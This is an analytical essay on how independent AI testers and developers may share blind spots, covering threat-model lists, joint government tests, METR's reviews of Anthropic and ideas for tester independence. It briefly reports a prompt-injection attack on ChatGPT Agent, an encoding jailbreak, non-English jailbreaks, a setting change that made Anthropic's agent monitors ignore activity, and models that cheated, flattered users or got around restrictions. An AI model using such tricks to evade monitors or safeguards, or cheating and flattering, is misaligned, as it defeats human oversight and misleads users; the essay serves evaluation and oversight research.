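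Some outside testers have worked at several of these stages. SecureBio advised Anthropic on its biological threat model, helped build its virology tests and later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its staff also helped write the STREAM standard with people from METR and other organisations. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but if SecureBio has misjudged which step is hardest for an attacker, the mistake could affect tests at both companies and the advice on how to report them.

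The list has also shaped law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic with similar policies, and notes that these policies became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. METR has provided technical assistance to the European AI Office, so the companies and at least one regulator have consulted some of the same people.

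Laws can also lead a company to cover a risk it had dropped. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and said it would address that risk through usage restrictions and misuse investigations. A year later, to meet legal requirements, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation alongside cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

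### Four lists compared

The lists that developers and outside testers use today overlap less than their common history suggests. Anthropic's entries below come from the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), and OpenAI's come mainly from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The entries for AISI and METR are based on the areas each has said it works on.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI | METR |
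|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Not a core threat model | Yes | Yes | Only as a skill in some tasks |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Not named separately | Yes |
| AI that acts outside human control | Yes | In its legal framework | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | In its legal framework | Yes | No |
| Surveillance | No | No | Not named | No |
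| Conventional weapons | No | No | Not named | No |

Loss of control, in one form or another, is the only threat on all four lists. METR leaves out biological weapons because it specialises. Its 2024 protocol warns that it would not catch a model that advises people on creating a pandemic or makes convincing fake videos, and recommends separate tests for such risks. This division of labour works as long as somebody else runs those tests.

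Anthropic leaves cyberattack out of its core threat models, though it still tests hacking ability, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Mowshowitz called the omission odd. He understood the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic needed to deal with hacking in practice. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, points out that the August list isn't meant to be exhaustive.

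OpenAI's list may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

None of the four lists names surveillance or conventional weapons, but Anthropic has found misuse involving both. Anthropic (2026) sorts the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include these two as well as influence operations, scams and fraud. A team at the company looks for these dangers, but the company leaves them off its catastrophic list because it considers other harms worse. A tester who used that list to decide what needs outside checking would leave surveillance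 entirely to the developer.

Some developers start from a different idea of risk. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere emphasise risks in particular applications, while most other developers concentrate on catastrophic risks.

### Agreed and disputed threats

Irving writes that where developers agree on the details of a threat and have put defences in place, AISI can concentrate on breaking those defences. His example is safeguards against using AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is harder to work on because there is "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details".

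"Loss of control" is the only danger on all four lists, but people disagree about what it means. For example, some may have in mind a model that copies itself to other computers, and others a model that secretly sabotages safety research. This disagreement makes results harder to compare, but it also makes it less likely that every tester will overlook the same version of the danger.

When a developer and a tester share a threat model, the tester can more easily show that a defence fails, because both accept what counts as failure. The tester can then spend nearly all its time on the attack. This is efficient if the developer has identified the right danger. If it hasn't, the tester may break the defence, the developer may repair it, and both may become more confident about a danger that isn't the main one.

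Outside testers sometimes challenge the threat model itself. In February, Anthropic argued that its models were far from able to automate research fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that this argument had not accounted for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research, though the change may have had other causes.

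METR could find this gap because Anthropic had published its reasoning as well as its test results. The August report goes further and divides the case for low risk from misaligned models into eight claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Putting that assumption in writing is useful because a critic can cast doubt on it by describing just one plausible, neglected route to disaster.

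UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government testers in the international network agree that they must say what they are testing for. They have not settled whether every test also needs a threat model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. A threat model ties a test to a concrete danger. A test without one is harder to interpret, but it may reveal an ability that nobody had thought to worry about.

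### Who writes the tasks and who scores them

Even with an agreed list of dangers, someone has to turn each one into tasks and decide what counts as a failure. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied who did this by recording the role of each of the network's ten member institutes in its three published joint tests (November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025). They distinguished authority over a test's design, such as the choice of harms and scoring rules, from control of the computers, data, money and model access it needs.

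In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and the UK had leading roles in each. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises without leading either. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Since Canada is a rich country, a lack of money can't fully explain this pattern.

Kenya's part in the design grew. In the second exercise, its staff checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the third, which tested agents, they built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which brought regional risks into the test. Among the institutes without a leading role, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. But Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform, and the scoring followed the lead's instruments and framework, so Kenya didn't set the rules for deciding whether a model had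 behaved dangerously.

The AI graders in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, the graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least authority over the graders. India has no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over them.

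The second exercise complicates this, because its automated grader disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), ahead of Telugu (15.0%), although Japan had helped to lead the exercise. Authority over a test evidently doesn't guarantee good grading in one's own language. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from their records whether the division of authority caused the grading errors.

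The paper lists several other limits. It relies on public documents, which may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than everyone else's, so a role may have existed even if the documents don't mention it. The documents also don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose not to run models or had no opportunity to. Companies' access contracts are private. Three researchers settled each classification by discussion and did not calculate how often they had agreed beforehand. The study also covers twelve African evaluation projects, but these are not a representative sample, and the standard used to assess them fits some of them poorly. Two of the twelve are Kenya's parts in the joint tests, so the two halves of the study are not independent evidence for the same pattern.

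One of the African projects shows how people with a different background can notice a gap in a test. Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical knowledge, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions. They ran no models, so they did not show that any model gives bad advice about diseases such as malaria. But if their criticism is right, a tester with no ties to OpenAI could run HealthBench perfectly and still learn too little about how a model would serve patients in Kenya.

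### The case for a common list

Testers may agree on a danger because the evidence for it is good. McCaslin and colleagues note that national security and law enforcement specialists have long studied the misuse of chemical and biological agents. These specialists did not get their concern from AI companies, so their agreement counts for more. Concern about cyberattacks is also better supported now that models have broken into real organisations' systems, as happened during tests in 2026.

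This defence is weaker for loss of control, because the people who study it have closer ties to developers. They could still be right, and some of the summer's agents did get around restrictions. But evidence that the listed dangers are real can't show that the list is complete.

A common list of threat models also makes results easier to compare. If one tester reports on "biological misuse" by novices and another on help for trained scientists, readers can't tell whether different results come from the AI models or the questions. The standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues asks companies to state the threat model behind each test, say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. Readers could then see whether two reports rest on the same assumption.

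Common categories would even make shared blind spots easier to measure. But a list becomes harder to change as more people use it. A tester who assumes the attacker is a scientist rather than a novice may have a more realistic test, but can no longer compare the results with those for any earlier model or with those of testers who still assume a novice.

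## What outside testers caught and what they all missed

Outside testers have found a fair number of faults that developers missed, which suggests that shared people, methods and tools don't make them redundant. But this is weaker evidence than it seems that testers are free of the developer's blind spots. In the earlier example with 100 faults, even a like-minded tester finds half of the faults the developer missed. To learn whether testers share a developer's blind spots, we need to know why the developer hadn't found each fault first.

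When outside testers found something before the developer did, they may have had different skills or methods, or they may only have added more hours of work. Deeper access can't explain it, because the developer always has the most access, though it can explain why one outside test found more than another.

| Test | What the testers did | What they reported | Likeliest reason for the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
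| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Read the company's argument about automated research | The evidence did not adequately support the conclusion | Different people, with experience of similar surveys |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Studied internal data and interviewed staff | Models were improving about twice as fast as before, and the August report had understated this | Deeper access than earlier tests, and a different judgement of what to tell the public |
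| CAISI on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Attacked the product as a hacker would | Two security flaws that an attacker could combine with a trick on the AI | Different skills |
| AISI and CAISI on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Tried to get past the safeguards | Several ways through | More time, helped by deep access |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on each other's models, 2025 | Ran their own tests on the other company's public models | Some models helped with misuse too readily | Different tests |

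### METR and the pace of research at Anthropic

In 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. METR neither requested nor received access to try those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

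The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast", partly because of evidence Anthropic redacted, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

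Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they do not seem to have simply found what they expected. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) He adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Data on the unreleased models made that much harder to believe.

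METR (2026) had less access in an earlier test in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks with only a little extra information from Anthropic. It could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities and judged the model "roughly on-trend". This result doesn't contradict the later assessment, which measured the company's rate of progress rather than a single model. But METR learned far more about Anthropic when it could see the company's data. Access had also helped with GPT-5 in 2025, when an AI review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

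Anthropic already had all the data that METR saw, so a difference in access can't explain their disagreement about the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

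METR had read both versions, as it had for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and could tell the public that one gave a rosier impression than the other. It did not discover an acceleration that Anthropic had overlooked. Comparing the versions is valuable, but a tester could do it even if it missed all the same problems as the developer.

METR's criticism of the February report is better evidence of independent judgement. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff about how they used its models. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The sample size alone was a serious problem, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to about 17%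 of their colleagues could disagree. Anthropic's researchers could have worked that out, but METR had studied this kind of survey and was less inclined to trust it.

In the autumn, Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was just as wary of these polls, which it treated as very loose evidence.

An outsider without special access has since questioned METR's own reasoning. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

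progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With this formula, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli concludes that AI's direct share of the acceleration falls below 50%. This doesn't settle the matter, because he could not see the redacted evidence and METR had called its own figure substantially uncertain. But he could raise the objection from the published reasoning alone, which is a reason to publish reasoning even when the data must stay secret.

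Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She worked at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

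Anthropic is not the only company where METR has found problems: in October it reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

### Ways past the safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that British and American government testers had reported to them. CAISI, the American tester, had examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and web browser on a person's behalf, and found two conventional security flaws. CAISI's engineers first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI had other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI by feeding it hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

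Finding this attack took knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI, and someone who knew only one might have dismissed the flaws. Different skills therefore plausibly exposed a fault that was hard for OpenAI to see, although its own security experts might have found it with more time.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. The government testers working with Anthropic found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations by encoding them, and the company redesigned its safeguards rather than just blocking that trick. Both companies had given the testers unusual access, including versions of the models with fewer protections. Such access saves time because testers can tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

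These findings are weaker evidence about blind spots. People can phrase a forbidden request in countless ways, so another skilled attacker will usually find a new way through, even if they think exactly like the developer's staff. AI Security Institute staff have argued that government testers can also draw on national security expertise that others lack. The public accounts don't show that this expertise helped here.

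### When two developers tested each other

Anthropic and OpenAI simultaneously published tests of each other's public models in August 2025. The tests used simulated scenarios to look for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). No model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

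VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, resistant to jailbreaks. But o4-mini did badly on another kind of test. The results can both be right, because a model can resist an elaborate trick and still agree to a plain request. A company that ran only one of the tests would have misjudged the model.

Few labs and outside testers have backgrounds as similar as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both companies employ people who study the same dangers. Their tests still differed enough to be worth exchanging, which suggests that people with similar backgrounds can develop different methods. A rival also has a commercial reason to look hard for faults.

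The exercise can't show how many faults both companies missed, because nobody with a different background ran equivalent tests on the same models. It is also unclear how much the developers already knew. OpenAI may have known that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help and released it anyway, which would be a disagreement about acceptable risk rather than an oversight.

### Faults that somebody else found

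In a clear case of a shared miss, a developer and an outside tester would both have looked for the same kind of fault and failed to find it, and someone else would then have found it. Few public cases meet all these conditions.

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for faults. Later that year, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu, and found that for 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer. OpenAI had acknowledged at release that it had built and tested its protections mostly in English and from an American point of view. Fifty more experts working in English would probably have missed the problem too. METR's predecessor had also tested GPT-4, but for its ability to act on its own, so it had no reason to test harmful requests in other languages.

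In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people and encourage bad ideas. Users were the first to raise the alarm publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for sycophancy and other results looked good. This was the developer's failure, and because no outside tester is known to have examined the update, it is not evidence that outside testers also overlooked sycophancy.

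Two of the 2026 cases described earlier involved faults in the systems around the model rather than in the model itself. For about half a year, neither Irregular nor Anthropic noticed that a test environment was online. Anthropic also ran contractor chats for eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of that name, notes that after the company disclosed the gap, it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". Anthropic had therefore assumed better protection than it had when it reached its reassuring verdict in February.

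Frontier Security publicised Kimi K3's cheating after AISI and CAISI had tested the model. This is a poor example of a problem that both earlier testers missed, because the cheating depended on Frontier Security's own test environment.

In most of these cases, people looked in the wrong place, and the fault was fairly easy to see once somebody looked in the right place. This suggests that shared threat models and habits mattered more than a lack of skill. However, the cases may be unrepresentative, because faults that are hard for everyone to find are the least likely to have come to light.

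### Estimating what nobody found

Statisticians have a way to estimate how many faults remain unseen by comparing two testers' lists. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark a netful, put the fish back and see how many marked ones turn up in the next net. If the first tester finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂, and m faults are on both lists, then the total number of faults is roughly:

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

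The second tester's list serves as a sample of all the faults. The share of that list that the first tester also found, m/n₂, estimates the share of all faults that the first tester found. Dividing the first tester's count, n₁, by this share gives the estimated total. But the second list is a fair sample only if the two testers' results are independent.

In the example with 100 faults, each tester finds 82, and 73 of these are the same. The first tester finds 73 of the second tester's 82 faults, so it appears to catch 89% of all faults, but the true figure is 82%. The formula gives a total of 92 faults. The two lists contain 91 different faults between them, so the formula implies that about one is still unseen, when there are really nine.

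The table compares these testers with two other pairs of testers who are individually just as good. In the last pair, each tester has trouble finding ten faults that the other finds easily.

| Pair of testers | Each finds | Both find | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten hard faults | 82 | 73.0 | 92.1 | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| Independent misses | 82 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
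| Ten different hard faults each | 82 | 66.6 | 101.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

When two testers tend to find the same faults, the formula underestimates how many they missed. The like-minded pair misses more than three times as many faults as the last pair, but the formula would put the number at less than a third as many. Because the testers agree on nearly everything, they seem thorough. A third tester of the same kind would make this worse by adding only one or two new faults to the list, which would seem to confirm that hardly any remained.

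Developers usually fix the faults they find before an outsider starts, so the lists can't overlap. A variant of the method works without overlap by assuming that both testers are equally skilled. If the developer fixes 82 faults and the outside tester then finds nine more, the estimate is again 92, with the same error.

Testers with different specialities cause the opposite problem. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to work on its own, while SecureBio tested the model for biological risks. Their lists of faults would have almost nothing in common, so m would be close to zero and the formula would give a total that is far too high. The formula makes sense only for testers who were looking for the same kinds of faults, and AI testers rarely publish lists complete enough to check.

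Faults discovered after release could provide a rough check on the formula. Suppose it predicted one unseen fault and users reported eight over the following year, counting rewordings of the same jailbreak as one. Either the testers' misses were correlated or the users were looking for things the testers had never considered, and both would be worth investigating.

### Which findings reach the public

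A record like this one can include only published findings, and developers have some control over what testers publish. The terms can vary widely even for the same tester and company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording (METR, 2026). METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

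In October, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review of the misalignment section of its risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing, and that the reviewers made minor edits after feedback from the company but did not change their conclusions.

METR's candour about these terms helps readers a good deal, but readers can't tell from published reviews how often developers use a veto. If a company blocked a review, readers wouldn't see the statement disclosing that either. Even if a long series of published reviews all report "no redactions", several others may have been blocked.

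A developer can also prevent a finding by cancelling the check that might produce it. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. METR disclosed this, and that one of its team members had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

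These pressures could make testers look less useful or more useful than they are. Suppose outside testers run 40 tests and find something the developer missed in ten of them, or 25%. If developers block publication of five of those ten and nothing else, the public sees five successes in 35 tests, or 14%. If developers block nothing but testers write up only ten of the 30 tests that found nothing new, the public sees ten successes in 20 tests, or 50%. Companies also have reasons to publicize some successes, since a fault that a government tester found and the company fixed within a day reflects well on both of them.

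## Rules and practices meant to keep testers' errors apart

Most rules on the independence of outside testers protect them from pressure. They limit who may pay a tester, what a developer may withhold and which findings it may remove from a report. Few of these rules would help an honest, well-funded tester who looks for faults in the same places as the developer. Some practices from engineering, banking and forensic science might help, though each reduces skill, speed or comparability.

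### What the standards require

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a set of minimum conditions, AEF-1, for outside tests. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it meets each part. SecureBio asks developers for versions of the model without safety filters, refuses any payment that depends on the results and chooses its own methods. Developers may have confidential information removed from its reports, but may not remove results because they look bad. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars people from testing a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

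Brundage and colleagues propose rules for a future auditing profession. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them, because a full ban might leave too few experts. They also discourage relying on one client. In other fields, the threshold for concern is often 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client, but a tester paid equally by five developers would get 20% from each.

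The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, sorts outside tests by purpose. Some confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, some examine the same safety claim with different methods, and others supply expertise that the developer lacks. The second kind is close to forced diversity. But the Forum sets no rule on testers' shareholdings or past jobs, and it wants shared frameworks and benchmarks so that people can compare results.

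| Document | Money | Access and publication | People | Methods and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No pay tied to results; no direct shares | Sufficient access; no removal of results for being unfavourable | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Tester chooses its methods |
| Brundage and colleagues | No direct shares for lead auditors; no heavy reliance on one client | Deep access to non-public information | Waiting periods between labs and auditors; public registers | Auditor chooses its methods; many auditors with varied methods |
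| Kalkar and colleagues | Companies pay into a common fund, which assigns testers | An arbitrator settles disputes over access | Certification, skill tests and mixed professions | Plan recorded before testing; money reserved for replication |
| Frontier Model Forum | No rule on shares | Access suited to the type of test | No rule on past jobs | Different methods for some tests; shared benchmarks |

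The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, welcomed powers that would let the European Commission see whatever a developer's own employees can see. Experts on the Commission's scientific panel must show that they are independent of any AI provider when they apply and throughout their term (European Commission, 2025). Because that period begins with the application, the rule mainly covers current ties.

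American laws mostly deal with money and competence. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire "competent" and "financially independent" auditors every year. California will certify testers who show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use them. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a tester's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Kalkar and colleagues come closest to treating shared assumptions as a separate problem, but they offer no remedy for ideological conflicts of interest and call for more research. Their common fund would change how testers are paid, as would the plan in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, under which the Frontier Model Forum's founding members would make the first payments. A tester could draw its whole income from such a fund and still hire the same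 people and run the same software as before.

The rules come from a fairly small group of people. At least four of AEF-1's authors also worked on the auditing proposal, as did four of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The advice may be good, but agreement among these documents is weak evidence that they cover everything important.

### Whom to hire next

A testing organisation can afford one more evaluator. One candidate used to work at the developer and misses 18% of faults. The other has never worked for an AI company and misses 30%. On miss rate alone, the developer's former employee looks like the better choice.

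But the developer and the organisation's like-minded team have already found 91 of the 100 faults in the earlier example. The new evaluator can help only with the other nine, about eight of which are hard to find. The table shows how many would still be undetected after each hire.

| Extra evaluator | Share of all faults missed | Faults still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 9.0 |
| Former lab researcher with the team's strengths and weaknesses | 18% | 7.4 |
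| Former lab researcher who remembers five hard faults the developer never checked | 14% | 4.1 |
| Outsider who finds the team's hard faults no harder than others | 30% | 2.7 |
| Outsider who also has more trouble with the hard faults | 30% | 6.3 |

The like-minded lab researcher finds fewer than two of the nine remaining faults, and the first outsider finds about six. An outsider of that kind could miss 82% of all faults and still be as useful as the like-minded lab researcher. But the better choice depends on the two people, because a former employee who knows what the developer skipped is more useful than an outsider who struggles with the same faults as everyone else. The last row assumes that this outsider misses a quarter of the easy faults and three quarters of the hard ones.

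A CV won't show any of this, but the organisation could hold a trial in which both candidates look for ten old faults that its team missed and someone else found later. By the table's figures, the like-minded lab researcher would find five or more only about 2% of the time, and the first outsider about 95% of the time. Old faults may differ from new ones, and the organisation would have to choose faults that neither candidate had heard of. But the trial would still measure what the organisation needs much more closely than a general test of skill would.

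The outsider is also likely to be slower at first. Someone who has never set up a large model may need weeks of help from colleagues, and outside testers sometimes get less than a week with a model. Hiring the outsider therefore makes more sense for an organisation that can train people between tests than for one that needs help immediately.

### Disclosure, waiting periods and recusal

Publishing testers' past employers is the least burdensome remedy. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A register would help researchers count moves between developers and testers, a figure that is currently missing, though it wouldn't change how anybody thinks. The main drawback is some loss of privacy, especially in small teams.

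Waiting periods, also called cooling-off periods, mainly address self-interest. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar wait before taking senior financial jobs at a client. Charnock and colleagues recommend a wait before evaluators join a developer's competitor, chiefly to protect trade secrets. Such a wait might also reduce leniency towards future employers, which the patent study found among patent examiners.

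Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, so lab staff would also have to wait before auditing a former employer. The wait could weaken old loyalties, but it is a poor remedy for blind spots. Leading labs release a new model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a one-year wait covers about six releases. By then, much of what a former employee remembers about unchecked faults will be out of date. Habits of thought may last longer. Geoffrey Irving still had his "AI lab blinders" on when he left DeepMind.

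When a long waiting period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues would let recent lab staff work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while somebody else leads the audit. This is probably the best employment rule for limiting shared blind spots, because the team gets the person's knowledge without letting that person decide what to examine. The lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, so Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

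Recusal takes a person off a particular test, which removes a motive for leniency but can also deprive the tester of an expert, as with Paul Christiano at CAISI. A rule against owning shares would keep out some people who recently left a developer, however independently they think, because many developers are private companies whose former employees can't sell their shares at short notice. Blanket suspicion of lab experience does more harm, and may be why the government dropped Collin Burns as CAISI's director.

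### Rotating inspectors

An inspector who spends years at one company may come to regard its faults as normal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. With two, a regulator can replace one at a time, and the other can teach the newcomer how the plant works. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the idea to whole organisations. The common fund would either rotate assignments among qualified testers or choose between them by open competition.

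Rotation should weaken friendships and bring in people who haven't yet accepted the company's explanations. It does less about a blind spot the whole field shares, because the replacement probably trained with the same people as the inspector who left. In the example with 100 faults, each like-minded tester has a one-in-ten chance of finding a particular hard fault, so there is a 59% chance that five in a row will all miss it.

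Frequent rotation also wastes what testers learn about a company's systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways around the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting on an agent made its activity appear to come from somewhere else, and the monitors then ignored it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A tester who had to start again at a different company every few weeks would find fewer flaws of this kind.

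### People from other professions

There is better evidence for mixing professions. In the railway signalling study, people who read the code and people who ran it missed different faults, and CAISI needed both security and AI skills for its attack on ChatGPT Agent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends borrowing methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering, though it notes that experts who know another field deeply and are also skilled at testing AI are still scarce. RAND's *Canary* is an attempt to address this shortage through a partnership in which RAND, a policy research institute, contributes its research experience and METR contributes its experience of testing AI agents.

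Kalkar and colleagues want a broader mix of testers, including interviewers, people who know the setting in which an organisation will use the AI system, and members of the communities it affects. They point to a framework for accessibility testing in which disabled people help look for faults and testing takes place in homes and workplaces as well as on a tester's computer. A blind user may find within minutes that an AI assistant describes the wrong button on a web page, which a sighted security researcher might never check.

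Such people help most when they can decide what to test. A nurse hired only to grade answers to existing medical questions can't add a missing question about malaria. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to produce tests: governments write them, governments work with contractors, other groups write them with grants, or AI companies write them. Grants may be the easiest way to reach people who would never apply for a job at a testing organisation.

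Outsiders will also raise some false alarms, and someone has to explain to them how the model works without talking them out of good ideas. Requiring formal qualifications could make outsiders harder to hire. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warns that overly strict credentials could restrict the supply of evaluators. If everyone has to pass the same exam, they may all learn to overlook whatever the syllabus omits.

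### A second framework, a second grader and private tests

None of the four documents in the table appears to require a second evaluation framework or a grader from another company. But SecureBio discloses the frameworks, tools and settings behind its results, so readers can at least see when two testers relied on the same software.

A tester can benefit from a second framework by rerunning only a sample of tasks in it. If a bug in the usual framework spoils 5% of tasks, a random sample of 50 would include at least one spoiled task about 92% of the time. Rerunning the sample would have a good chance of exposing a setting such as Docker's open network, which METR's Hawk handles differently. But someone has to maintain the second framework and investigate every difference in the results, and most of the differences will probably be harmless.

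Adding a second grader takes less work, because it can score the same transcripts as the first. The benefit depends on choosing a grader that makes different mistakes, and the main added work is having people read the transcripts on which the two disagree.

A developer that sees a tester's questions can train its model on them or fix only the faults they reveal. Over several releases, the remaining faults would increasingly be ones those questions can't detect. To prevent this, SecureBio reports only summary scores and doesn't share the answers to its private tests with developers. It also keeps some tasks that no outside body sees, and checks whether models do worse on these than on the others.

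A tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's computers to get any answers. A "double-blind" method from the nonprofit OpenMined and others is meant to let a tester examine a model without showing the developer the questions or receiving the model itself. They tried it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The method should help keep a good test useful for longer, but it can't improve a test that asks the wrong questions. Other testers also can't reuse a secret test, which makes results harder to compare.

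### Writing down the dangers before the briefing

A developer's briefing can save a tester days of work, but it also suggests where to look. Kalkar and colleagues want testers to record a plan before they start, listing the questions they will ask and the evidence they need, and to explain any later changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, called pre-registration, so that auditors can't choose their standard of success after seeing the results.

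Both proposals set the deadline at the start of testing, which may come after the briefing. A tester could therefore adopt the developer's whole threat model at the briefing and then register it. To limit this influence, the tester would have to write its own list of dangers before the briefing, add to it afterwards and publish both versions. Readers could then see which ideas came from the developer.

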